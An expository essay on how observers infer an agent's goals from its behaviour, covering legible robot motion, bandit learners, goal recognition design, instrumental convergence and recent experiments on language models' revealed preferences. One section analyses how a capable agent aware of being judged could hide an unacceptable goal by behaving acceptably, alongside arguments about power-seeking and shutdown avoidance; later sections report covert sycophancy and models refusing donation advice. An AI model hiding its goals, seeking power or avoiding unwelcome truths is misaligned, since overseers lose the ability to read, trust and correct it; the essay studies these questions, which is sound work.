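Making the path 3% longer raises the observer's confidence by nine percentage points. Researchers score a whole movement by averaging this probability over time, with extra weight on the early part, as *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes. This gives higher scores to robots that make their goal clear early, when the information is most useful to a person working beside them.

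Dragan and her colleagues tested the distinction between predictable and legible motion on people with no experience of robots, using movements by a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human. They confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict in practice as well as in theory. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites later studies that also found legible motion better at conveying a robot's intent.

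Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) found in *Generating Legible Motion* that exaggerating a robot's movement helped users only up to a limit. Beyond it, the movement confused them and they became less confident about what the robot intended. Under the formula, a wider swing always makes the goal clearer at the halfway point, but the formula compares only the goals the observer has in mind. A person who sees a very strange movement can begin to suspect a different goal or a malfunction.

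A legible movement is deliberate, whereas the short-sighted driver's trip off the road was a mistake. The robot has to plan its path and predict what an observer will infer from it, which is harder than finding the shortest route. A capable agent can therefore deliberately make itself unusually easy to read, as people do when they teach.

### Learners reveal more than experts

Observers can also learn how strongly an agent prefers some options to others by watching it before it becomes skilled. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studies a *bandit problem*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payouts, like someone trying several slot machines. The observer sees the choices but not the payouts.

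One learner tries every remaining option in turn and keeps an average payout for each, with a margin of error that shrinks as it gathers data. It drops an option when that option's average falls more than twice the margin below the highest average. An observer who knows this rule can calculate the margin from the number of tries, so when the learner drops an option, the observer can infer that the gap is about twice the margin at that moment. An option that the learner drops early is therefore much worse than the best, and one that it drops late is only slightly worse. A fully trained expert would choose the best option every time, so the observer couldn't tell how much worse the others are.

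Guo and colleagues prove that if a learner tries an inferior option n times, no method of estimating that option's value can guarantee an average error smaller than about 1/(16√n). Halving this limit takes four times as many tries. An observer can therefore find out less about bad options when the learner is better at avoiding them. In simulations with four options, the values of the worst ones were the hardest to estimate because the learner gave up on them soonest.

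Exploration helps the observer only if it depends on what the learner discovers. Suppose a learner chooses at random for a fixed period and then stays with whatever did best. The random choices would have been the same with any payouts, so they contain no information about how much the payouts differ. Even though the learner made many inferior choices, the observer can infer only which option seemed best.

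A learner's beliefs may also differ from the true payouts. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) therefore estimates how likely the learner is to pick each option at each point, and works backwards to the payout gaps the learner believes in. This is reliable only while the learner still has a fair chance of picking both the option in question and its eventual favourite. Once the learner is nearly certain to pick one option, a tiny error in the estimated probability becomes a large error in the gap, as with the tea drinkers who choose coffee once in 22,000 or 60,000 times. In the paper's simulations, the share of usable rounds fell towards zero as the learners settled on one option.

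### When skill makes goals easier to see

The perfect tea drinker hid the size of the gap only because the choice was always the same. Suppose the café now offers a free biscuit with the coffee, which the observer knows is worth 0.75 to this person. A maximiser who prefers tea by 0.5 switches to coffee, and one who prefers it by 1 or 2 doesn't. The average information from a single choice is now very different:

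| Choice | Perfect maximiser | Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| tea or coffee | 0 | 0.03 |
| tea, or coffee with a biscuit | 0.64 | 0.04 |

If the maximiser still chooses tea, a second offer with a biscuit worth 1.5 shows whether the gap is 1 or 2. Two choices then reveal with certainty what 100 ordinary choices by the Boltzmann-rational person revealed only 90% of the time. An observer can infer a skilled agent's goal when different goals call for different actions, because the agent reliably takes the right one, but not when the same action is best under every goal the observer is considering.

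The biscuit method requires the observer to know what the biscuit is worth. Gambles can provide a scale without that knowledge, as they did in Amin and Singh's varied environments. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) makes the same point about people's judgements of stretches of behaviour, where error-free preferences can reveal how strongly people prefer one option to another only if people compare *lotteries*, which give each outcome some probability. Even a perfect planner would reveal whether θ is at least 2 by accepting or refusing the gamble with a 40% chance of success.

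An observer who can't change the options may still learn more by comparing people of different skill. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) combines a perfect expert with others who have the same reward and fall short by no more than a known amount. Suppose the expert always chooses tea and an apprentice always chooses coffee. If the observer knows that the apprentice loses at most 1 unit of reward per choice, tea can be worth at most 1 more than coffee. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) drops the perfect expert and shows that the set of possible rewards shrinks as more imperfect demonstrators are added. Either way, the observer needs outside information about how far people fall short, because their choices alone don't show it.

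Perfect planning can also make it easier to see where someone is going. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) describes an airport hall with one entrance and two gates on opposite sides, for domestic and international flights. Passengers who take a shortest route can walk four steps up the hall before they have to turn and reveal which gate they are heading for. One well-placed barrier makes them choose a side at once, without lengthening the shortest route to either gate.

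*Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) then allows passengers to waste up to two steps. The destination can now stay hidden for six steps, and the single barrier no longer helps. The officials need three barriers to bring the number of hidden steps back to zero. In this hall, less efficient passengers are harder to read, because a step in one direction no longer rules out the gate on the other side.

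People don't always take the shortest route, so *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) uses models trained on human behaviour to choose how to change the environment. In experiments with human participants, the redesigned environments helped observers recognise people's goals efficiently.

The barriers work best on passengers who don't care whether anyone is watching. Keren and colleagues also consider passengers who use their spare steps to hide their destination, by setting out along an efficient route to the other gate. These passengers have to plan for both gates and know how far they can go before turning back would take too many steps. Planning well therefore helps a passenger who wants to hide a destination, even in a hall where walking efficiently would reveal it.

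## How shared subgoals hide final goals

Someone who watches a farmer turn the soil, sow, weed and put up a fence soon knows that the farmer wants a crop. But the farmer might plan to eat the crop, sell it or give it away, and the weeding would look the same. A *final goal* is one that an agent wants for its own sake, and a *subgoal* is one that it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Watching more weeding makes the observer surer of the subgoal, which is to grow a crop, but doesn't reveal the final goal.

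The simulated driver that planned seven steps ahead made the same manoeuvre regardless of how much it valued speed. Some subgoals reveal much less about what an agent values, because they are useful for nearly every final goal it could have.

### Instrumental convergence

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued for *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* lists Bostrom's subgoals as surviving, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and gaining resources. Other writers add power. An agent that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to cure diseases both need energy, and neither can do much towards its goal if someone switches it off.

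Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, describes hypothetical explorers who find a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. They could tell that intelligent beings had built it, because moving materials and energy efficiently is useful for many purposes. For the same reason, they couldn't tell from the pipes and cables alone what the structure was for.

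Skill makes agents more alike in how they solve problems. Arbital notes that two very strong chess engines are more likely to solve a problem the same way than two weak ones, whose quirks may lead them to different solutions.

An observer can also mistake a subgoal for a final goal. For example, someone who sees that every passenger on a plane has a ticket could wrongly conclude that passengers enjoy buying tickets. Potential shaping allows this mistake because it can move some of the reward from the trip to the ticket without changing what anyone does. Offering people a ticket for a cancelled flight would expose the error, but the observer would have to think of that test.

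### From a subgoal back to the goals behind it

Each subgoal has a set of final goals that would give an agent a reason to pursue it. When we see an agent pursue the subgoal, we can infer that its final goal is probably in that set, but not which one it is. The set is small if the subgoal is making a wedding cake, but it includes almost everything people want if the subgoal is making money.

The resources people acquire reveal especially little about their goals when those resources are easy to exchange. A traveller who collects a few hundred dollars' worth of local currency at the airport probably plans to make small purchases nearby, and someone who keeps gold at home may fear that paper money will collapse. We can infer this because cash and gold suit different purposes. If people could convert one into the other instantly and for free, the choice between them would reveal much less.

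Agents also have reasons to make resources more exchangeable. A medieval farmer couldn't heat a house with an ox or grind wheat with firewood, so an observer could learn something about his purpose from whether he was gathering firewood or feeding an ox. Today electricity can do both jobs, and someone who buys a generator might want it for either. Each new way of converting one kind of energy into another makes further conversions useful to more people, so technological progress may make it harder to infer people's purposes from the resources they collect.

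An observer will also see widely shared subgoals most often. This is an example of the *inspection paradox*, which also occurs at bus stops. If buses arrive at random, six minutes apart on average, only 37% of the gaps between them are longer than six minutes. But 74% of passengers arrive during those longer gaps, because more people turn up during a long gap than a short one.

Suppose ten agents each have a different final goal. Every agent needs money, information and safety, plus one thing that only its own goal requires. Only three of the thirteen kinds of subgoal are shared, but they make up three of each agent's four subgoals, so an observer who picks an agent and one of its subgoals at random will see a shared one 75% of the time. An agent with a dangerous goal could therefore spend most of its time doing what a harmless agent would do.

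Some evidence still gets through:

- The subgoal may conflict with some final goals. If the farmer knows that a hated government will seize the harvest, growing one at all suggests that starving the government is not the main aim.
- The subgoal may take a revealing form. Twenty hectares of maize are too much for one family's table.
- The steps towards it may have revealing side effects. A farmer who drains a wetland to plant crops probably doesn't care most about the birds that lived there.
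- The way an agent plans may be related to what it wants. For instance, long and elaborate preparations may suggest an ambitious goal. This clue is less reliable if the agent can change how it thinks.

Nobody knows how far an agent can get towards its final goal by pursuing shared subgoals alone. For ambitious goals it may be most of the way, since much of the work of making them achievable is acquiring knowledge that is useful for other things too. An agent whose goal could wait might spend nearly all its time gaining influence and act on the goal itself only at the end. The behaviour most specific to its goal may also be the hardest for an observer to interpret. For example, someone who had never heard of complex numbers would struggle to work out what a mathematician studying the Riemann hypothesis was trying to do.

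### How little each act reveals

When different goals lead to the same subgoal, an observer can take longer to infer which goal a planner has. For example, an observer might think that a planner has either goal A or goal B, and watch whether it gathers resources when it gets the chance. Able planners nearly always do so under either goal. Weak planners often fail to see how the resources would help, especially if they have goal B.

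| Planner | Chance of gathering with goal A | Chance of gathering with goal B | Effect of one such act on the odds of A | Acts in a row needed for odds of about 19 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| able | 0.95 | 0.93 | × 1.02 | 138 |
| weak | 0.8 | 0.3 | × 2.7 | 3 |

If the able planner gathers fifty times in a row, the odds of A rise by a factor of (0.95/0.93)⁵⁰, or about 2.9. If the weak planner gathers once, they rise by a factor of about 2.7, so that one act is nearly as informative as the able planner's fifty.

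Even this overstates what the observer will usually learn about the able planner. With goal A, it will pass up two or three chances in fifty on average. Each refusal multiplies the odds of A by 0.05/0.07, which cancels the evidence from about sixteen acts of gathering. After 48 acts of gathering and two refusals, the odds of A have risen by a factor of only 1.4. After 47 and three, they are back where they started. If the planner is just repeating one decision, the later acts are not separate evidence and add even less than these figures imply.

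The observer learns much more when the planner uses what it has gathered. Suppose it uses the resources in a way that has a probability of 0.9 under goal A and 0.05 under goal B. That one act multiplies the odds of A over B by 18, about as much as 136 acts of gathering. But this evidence may come too late for an observer who wanted to know the goal before the planner had the resources.

A game described by Gallow has the same structure. An agent sees a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Suppose there are ten prizes, the agent knows their order, and it cares only about which prize it gets. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a 90% chance that it waits on the first day. Each wait rules out only that day's prize, so after five days of waiting, five candidates remain. The observer learns which prize the agent wanted when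 it takes one, or when it has passed up all but the last.

### An agent that knows it is being judged

So far the agent has hidden its goal by accident, but an agent that knows an observer is judging it may also have a reason to behave as an agent with acceptable goals would. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) grants that systems with goals people would reject may have an incentive to deceive people about those goals, though he doubts the broader argument for expecting AI systems to seek power.

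If such an agent succeeds completely, its behaviour has the same probability whether its goal is acceptable or not:

P(behaviour | acceptable goal) = P(behaviour | hidden goal)

If a good act is equally likely whether an agent's final goal is acceptable or not, observing it doesn't change the odds. An observer who started with odds of 8 to 1 that the goal was acceptable will still have odds of 8 to 1 after a thousand such acts.

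Good behaviour is still evidence against agents that would not have hidden their goals. Suppose the observer starts with these probabilities:

| Kind of agent | At the start | After long good behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| acceptable goal | 80% | 89% |
| unacceptable goal, would have shown it | 10% | 0% |
| unacceptable goal, hides it | 10% | 11% |

The observer becomes more confident that the goal is acceptable, but never more than 89% confident, however long the good behaviour continues. If greater ability moves most of the agents in the second row to the third, good behaviour becomes weaker evidence. With 1% in the second row and 19% in the third, the limit falls to 81%.

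To hide its final goal completely, an agent has to know that someone is judging it, predict what an acceptable agent would do, and care enough about the future to give up whatever it could gain by acting differently now. All of these seem easier for a capable planner. Instrumental convergence also means the agent has less to give up, because it can gather resources for a hidden purpose in acceptable ways. The passengers who hid their destination in Keren and colleagues' airport hall could take only a few extra steps to do so, whereas an agent pursuing shared subgoals may not need a detour at all.

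### Are smarter agents harder to predict?

According to a separate argument, greater intelligence makes an agent harder to predict, even if it isn't hiding anything. To predict what an agent will do, an observer has to know its situation, its values and what it expects its actions to lead to. A more intelligent agent has a better model of the world, and an observer with a worse model can't reproduce it. By this argument, an agent sufficiently more intelligent than its observer is impossible to predict.

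Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that anyone who could predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. But a weaker player can still predict some things correctly. For example, a beginner who sees that Deep Blue can give checkmate on the next move can predict that it will win.

Unpredictability is also a poor measure of intelligence. According to Arbital, an agent that is less competent than people overall might still surprise them because it searches options that they handle badly. Conversely, a perfect player's moves in a simple game may be easy to predict if everyone knows the best strategy.

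In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that he is too weak a chess player to tell the world champion Garry Kasparov from "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. In any position, he can only guess the best move he can find, so he makes the same prediction for both players. But if he believes that Kasparov is the better player, he expects Kasparov to win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes the general point that as a program becomes more intelligent, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their final outcome.

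A commenter on *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, objects that coins have this property too. Nobody can predict a single fair toss, but about half of many tosses will be heads, and a coin isn't intelligent. Another commenter, under *Belief in Intelligence* itself, answers a similar objection about a pinball machine. Once we know the probability of each bounce, we can calculate where the ball will end up, but knowing the probability of each of Kasparov's choices isn't enough to predict the result. Yudkowsky's guesses about individual moves were the same for both players, so they alone would give him no reason to expect Kasparov to win. He expected this because he knew that Kasparov wanted to win and was good at it.

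This rebuts the claim that a weaker observer can predict nothing, but it helps less with inferring goals, because Yudkowsky predicts the outcome from a goal he already knows. An observer who doesn't know the goal has to work backwards from outcomes, which can be easy once the game is over. If a very strong player keeps losing to beginners, the player probably isn't trying to win, even if we don't understand a single move. But outside chess there may be no final position to look at yet, and the outcomes so far may be subgoals that many agents share.

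Instrumental convergence also lets us predict some behaviour without knowing the agent's goal. Arbital argues that we can expect a superintelligent agent to gather resources whether it wants paperclips or diamonds, even though we can't predict how it will do so. But if we expect an able planner to behave this way under either goal, we learn almost nothing about which goal it has when we see it do so.

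The argument from unpredictability has a second part, which Yudkowsky's reply doesn't address. A more capable agent can pursue a slightly wrong goal much further, so people need to know its goal more precisely. Suppose someone asks a farmer to grow as much wheat as possible and forgets to say that the hedgerows should stay. A farmer with a spade will leave most of them standing, but a farmer with bulldozers may not.

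### Doubts about convergence

All of this matters less if able agents with different goals behave differently. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that a subgoal would be useful to many agents from the claim that many agents will pursue it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, Gallow says that being a billionaire would be useful to him, but that he values the time it would take more than the money.

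If agents with different final goals share many subgoals, an observer can learn from the opportunities an agent turns down. Someone who passes up an easy theft reveals more than someone who accepts a salary, since most people accept salaries. But an agent that knows it is being judged might turn down the theft for show, so this evidence is strongest when the agent has no reason to think anyone will find out.

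Gallow tests convergence by supposing that an agent's desires are random. Each complete way the world could be, including what the agent does, gets a value independent of all the others. He finds that such an agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, allow more choices later and, in many simple cases, keep its desires unchanged. He doesn't find a general bias towards survival, resources or better technology. An agent biased towards having more choices later might prefer repeated rounds of Russian roulette to a safe option that ends the game.

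His results also limit how alike agents' choices can be. In a single decision between three acts, each act has at least a 25% chance of being chosen, so none can have more than a 50% chance. Observing one such choice by a perfectly rational agent with random desires therefore gives at least 1.04 nats of information about those desires, out of a possible 1.10. In the invented example, by contrast, the able planner gathered resources more than 90% of the time under either goal.

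But Gallow's agent is as likely to dislike gathering resources for its own sake as to like it, so its choices partly reveal which actions it likes. Many real agents care mainly about results. The ten-prize game, where the agent cares only about the prize, shows how strong a shared tendency can be in such agents. How much convergence hides an agent's final goals depends on whether the agent cares about actions themselves or mainly about their results, and we can't learn that by assuming random desires.

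In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to convergence. He treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. An agent with a random goal is more likely to choose one option over another if it offers everything the other does and more. But real options usually offer different kinds of power, and he proves that no complete ranking of them can predict which kind such an agent is more likely to choose.

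His proof compares two kinds of power, which are easiest to see with four possible outcomes. The *veto* lets the agent rule out one outcome and gives the other three equal chances. The *boost* lets it raise one outcome's chance to a half and gives each of the others a sixth. An easy-to-please agent values three outcomes at 1 and the other at 0, while a hard-to-please agent values one at 1 and the rest at 0.

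| Agent | Expected value of the veto | Expected value of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent takes the veto and the other takes the boost. An observer who records only that both sought power will miss that they sought different kinds, which reveals something about their goals.

An important exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that it would tempt agents with most kinds of goals, unless they already expected to do very well without it or seeking it had very serious downsides. Agents that have to live among many others, where none can hope for such power, face more trade-offs, so their choices should reveal more about their goals. Convergence would therefore hide goals most in agents that could gain near-absolute power, whose goals are the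 most important to know.

Other critics question particular steps. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) denies that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. If that is right, an agent's past behaviour may be evidence about goals it no longer has.

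When an agent's behaviour hardly changes the odds between possible final goals, an observer's conclusion depends mostly on what they believed at the start. Some theorists, including Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, tried to show what is true of most possible reward functions by counting the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. Under most of these assignments, an agent does better by avoiding shutdown, because a shut-down agent stays in one state for ever. Thorstad objects that we can infer little about any real agent from this count. Most rearrangements of a kind person's values would make them want to rob old ladies, but it doesn't follow that the person could easily have turned out that way.

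The count also depends on how we describe the options. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does only harmless things like counting sheep. Under the same method of counting, most reward functions would then favour going to Dreamland and staying there. We could reply that a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same, but then we would be assuming something about what the agent values instead of relying on the count.

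In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad argues that we want to know what will happen given designers' choices, and designers don't choose goals at random. This seems right, but training can also turn a subgoal into a final goal. In one experiment he describes, an agent trained to open chests with keys also came to value collecting keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. An agent that wanted only to open chests would also have collected keys during training.

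Thorstad expects such errors to become less likely as systems learn from a wider range of situations. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model could recognise what was wrong with the plan, but much weaker evidence about its final goals, because a system with other goals could have given the same answer if it understood what people approve of.

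## What the choices of AI models show about their preferences

Researchers can test whether preferences become harder to read as capability grows by putting the same questions to weak and strong language models. They have mostly found that more capable models choose more consistently. But a consistent ranking of options may not predict what a model does in other situations, and even a ranking that does may not show the model's final goal. A model that always picks geometry questions over gardening questions has a consistent preference, and if it also works harder on geometry, that preference generalises. We still wouldn't know whether the model wants to do geometry or just picks the questions it is most likely to get right.

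### How researchers turn choices into a ranking

A typical experiment shows a model two options and makes it pick one. After many such choices, researchers often fit a *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each option a score u and assumes that

P(model picks the first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u₁ − u₂ + α)))

Without α, this is the Boltzmann rule for two options. The number α measures *position bias*, a tendency to pick whichever option comes first, or second if α is negative. Suppose a model picks X over Y 90% of the time when X comes first and 50% of the time when X comes second. Under the formula, this difference is due to position, and the estimate is that X would win 75% of the time without the bias. Researchers often convert the scores to the Elo scale used for chess ratings, on which a 200-point lead means a 76% chance of winning and a 600-point lead means 97%.

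Two measures then summarise a model's choices. *Cycling* is the share of triples in which the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, violating the economists' consistency axioms. A model that chose by tossing a coin would produce a cycle in 25% of triples. *Strength* is how far, on average, an option's chance of winning is from 50%.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a similar method on 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a coffee mug, receiving $5,000 or stopping an attempt to shut the model down. They sampled pairs of outcomes and asked each model to choose from each pair 20 times, ten times in each order. They then fitted a statistical model in which the utility of each outcome varies around an average.

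The fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices on pairs left out of the fit, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Predictions were more accurate for models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76), and the rate of cyclic preferences fell below 1% in the largest models. When the options were gambles, larger models came closer to valuing each gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values. Models' choices implied that they ranked some groups' lives above others', which contradicted their answers when asked directly.

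These are stated preferences, because nothing followed from the answers. A model that preferred the mug did not get one.

### Making models do the task they choose

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required models to start work on whatever they picked. The team ran three experiments on 20 models from ten developers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

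In the first, a model chose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. Three tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Any model might choose the short version to save effort, so Wang and colleagues compared tedious and creative tasks that needed about the same amount of text. The models usually chose the short version more often when the task was tedious, and this gap grew with capability. The gap's correlation with a general capability index was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. It was 0.58 among nine models that answered without reasoning, but that could be chance with so few models.

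In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the website Quora, but 20 were based on essays that models wrote when Wang and colleagues let them choose any topic. Of these 400 essays, 84% were contemplative, often about memory or attention, and a language model invented questions that such essays would answer. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all the categories of human questions. Requests to explain a concept or troubleshoot a problem came next, while all 20 models tended to avoid ethical judgements and requests for recommendations.

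A larger set of 514 questions helped to show which features mattered. Each row of this table compares a question that has the feature with one that lacks it but is otherwise alike:

| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance that a model picks it |
|---|---|---|
| a good answer could help a lot | +204 | 76% |
| high risk of causing harm | −120 | 33% |
| an honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
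| explicit obscenity | −463 | 7% |

Wang and colleagues call the aversion to unwelcome truths *covert sycophancy*. These models avoid questions to which an honest answer would disappoint, rather than flattering their users as earlier models did. The estimates depend on each model's judgement of which questions have this feature, and the models' judgements agreed only moderately. The overall pattern was the same when Wang and colleagues used the majority's labels instead.

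The third experiment used 180 work tasks from nine sectors of the economy. Professional, scientific and technical work ranked highest and real estate lowest. The models' rankings of the sectors were less alike than their rankings of question categories, with a median correlation between two models of 0.53, compared with 0.79. Wang and colleagues cut off the work after 300 tokens (pieces of words) to save money, but the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

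Economists pay participants according to their choices because people generally want money. In these experiments, the only consequence of a choice was having to do the chosen task, which gives a model no reason to choose carefully if it doesn't care which task it does. The design therefore makes answers more trustworthy only for models that already have preferences about tasks.

### Does capability make choices more coherent?

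The more capable models had stronger preferences about both questions (a correlation of 0.51) and work tasks (0.55). They also cycled less when choosing between questions (−0.67). Wang and colleagues conclude that Mazeika and colleagues' findings hold for revealed preferences too.

Position bias explains part of this. On work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 964 Elo points, so it would pick the first of two equally attractive tasks 257 times as often as the second. Wang and colleagues removed this bias from the scores and from the measure of strength, but they measured cycling on the raw choices. If the options are shown in random order, a model that always picks the first will cycle as often as one that chooses at random. Without the most biased models, the correlation between capability and cycling was −0.60 across 14 models for questions, but only −0.25 across 13 models for work tasks,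 which could easily be chance.

Wang and colleagues prefer the figures that include every model, because choosing by position is incoherent whatever causes it. That seems right for testing whether a model's choices form a ranking. Those figures are less helpful for telling whether capable models have more coherent preferences or are just better at reading both options before they answer. The models that could reason before answering did have much smaller position biases on average. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), who compared ways of questioning 24 models, also warn that forcing a choice between two options mixes genuine preferences with artefacts of the format.

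How often a model's choices form cycles also depends on how strong its preferences are. Suppose a model gives three options scores of 2, 1 and 0 and follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Its ranking is consistent, but its choices are partly random, so choosing once between each pair will produce a cycle about 13% of the time. Doubling the scores lowers this to 3%. Capable models may therefore show both stronger preferences and fewer cycles simply because they choose less randomly.

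The more capable models in these experiments chose less randomly, which made their rankings easier to read. But as with the perfect tea drinker, less randomness doesn't make the size of a preference easier to read. When a model always picks one question over another, the fitted gap between their scores is finite only because Wang and colleagues penalized large scores. The leisure questions' lead, often hundreds of Elo points, may depend partly on that penalty.

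### When preferences fail to predict behaviour

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested whether a model's ranking carries over to separate conversations. They asked five leading models to compare 72 possible donation recipients in pairs and to rank 36 of them directly. The two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

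The models' preferences predicted their advice to users about where to donate even better, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But asking which recipient a user should support is almost the same as asking which one the model prefers. All five models also more often refused to give advice about recipients they liked less. Some explained these refusals by saying they had to remain neutral.

The link was much weaker when the models had to do something else. Slama and colleagues gave them reading-comprehension questions and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to recipients they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear effect. In one of the first two, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred to 89.5% for the most preferred. On longer tasks, which involved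 web research and computer security, no model showed a significant effect. That test used only ten recipients, and the researchers say it could have missed a small effect.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences affect the quality of their writing. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for a supposed competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low, such as saving the lives of people of a certain nationality. Three other language models, which were not told what the prize was, judged the entries.

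| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| prize the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| urged to do well, against not urged | 76.8% |
| told it is "world-class", against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| harmful prize, against no stated prize | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. The other rows rule out simpler explanations by showing that the models could write better when urged to, that the judges could detect the difference, and that harmful prizes affected the work. Zhou and Ackerman chose those prizes as things that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so a trained aversion to harm carried over to the writing, but the models' rankings of countries and religions did not.

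This doesn't prove that the rankings are meaningless. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may keep their preferences from affecting the quality of their work. Alternatively, the rankings may be associations the models picked up from text, with little influence on anything except answers to similar questions. Both explanations fit the results so far, but they predict different results if the training to be helpful were weaker.

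*Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how persistently models work at a task that leads to a donation depends on who receives the donation. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates models' preferences from their answers to questions, then uses those estimates to predict the outcomes of games. It looks only at the last round, where a failure to plan ahead cannot explain a wrong prediction. The predictions still differed from what the models did, most consistently in how much money the models themselves earned.

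### Inferring a model's costs from its decisions

The studies above measure how models rank outcomes. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) come closer to inverse reinforcement learning in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, because they infer a model's preferences from decisions with uncertain results. They gave four models descriptions of patients. Each model estimated the probability of an illness and separately decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision.

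The method estimates the penalties that would best explain these decisions. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. If p is the probability of illness, a diagnosis has an expected penalty of 1 − p and ruling the illness out has an expected penalty of 5p. The expected penalty is lowest if the model rules the illness out when p is below 10%, diagnoses it when p is above 50%, and defers in between. An observer who knows p can therefore infer the ratios between the penalties from the values of p at which the model switches decisions. Yamin and colleagues assume that the model is Boltzmann-rational, to allow for inconsistent decisions. They ask for the model's own probability because its choices, like Tony's choice of pizzeria, depend on its beliefs.

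They also asked the models to state their costs, and counted how many decisions each set of costs explained:

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs inferred from its decisions | Inferred, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

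The inferred costs have an advantage because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to the same decisions they were used to explain. Some models also deferred almost every time, which is easy to explain with a very low cost of deferring. Still, the models described their own decisions poorly. Adding the probability also raised the inferred cost of deferring, although the model had produced that number from the same evidence. The last column therefore doesn't show that the models had stable costs and only needed a reminder of the probability.

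The inferred costs partly predicted what would happen in a new situation. Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use, and the benefit they had predicted from this change correlated with the actual benefit at 0.56. The models mostly moved towards the requested costs, but often went too far or not far enough. GPT-5 moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of cases with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning.

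Recovering the reward that developers used in training is a different problem. Developers often train a model to maximise a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. If this training fully succeeds, the reward for giving answer y to prompt x is

r(x, y) = λ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + c(x)

Here π₀ is the starting model, π is the trained one and λ is the size of the penalty. Suppose training raises the probability of one answer from 10% to 40% and lowers that of another from 20% to 10%. The first answer's reward must then be higher than the second's by λ log 8, or about 2.1λ. Because c(x) can be any number, rewards can be compared this way only between answers to the same prompt. Cao and colleagues found the same kind of freedom in the values of states.

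The calculation requires the starting model, which outsiders often cannot get. Wang and colleagues had no access to the starting models for the 20 models they studied, so they could not test which preferences came from later training. They argue that the aversion to tedium is *emergent*, meaning the training objectives don't explain it, because developers want models to do tedious work. Without a comparison to the starting models, this remains a plausible guess. Even a perfectly recovered training reward might differ from what the model pursues, as with the agent that learned to collect keys when its designers rewarded it for opening chests.

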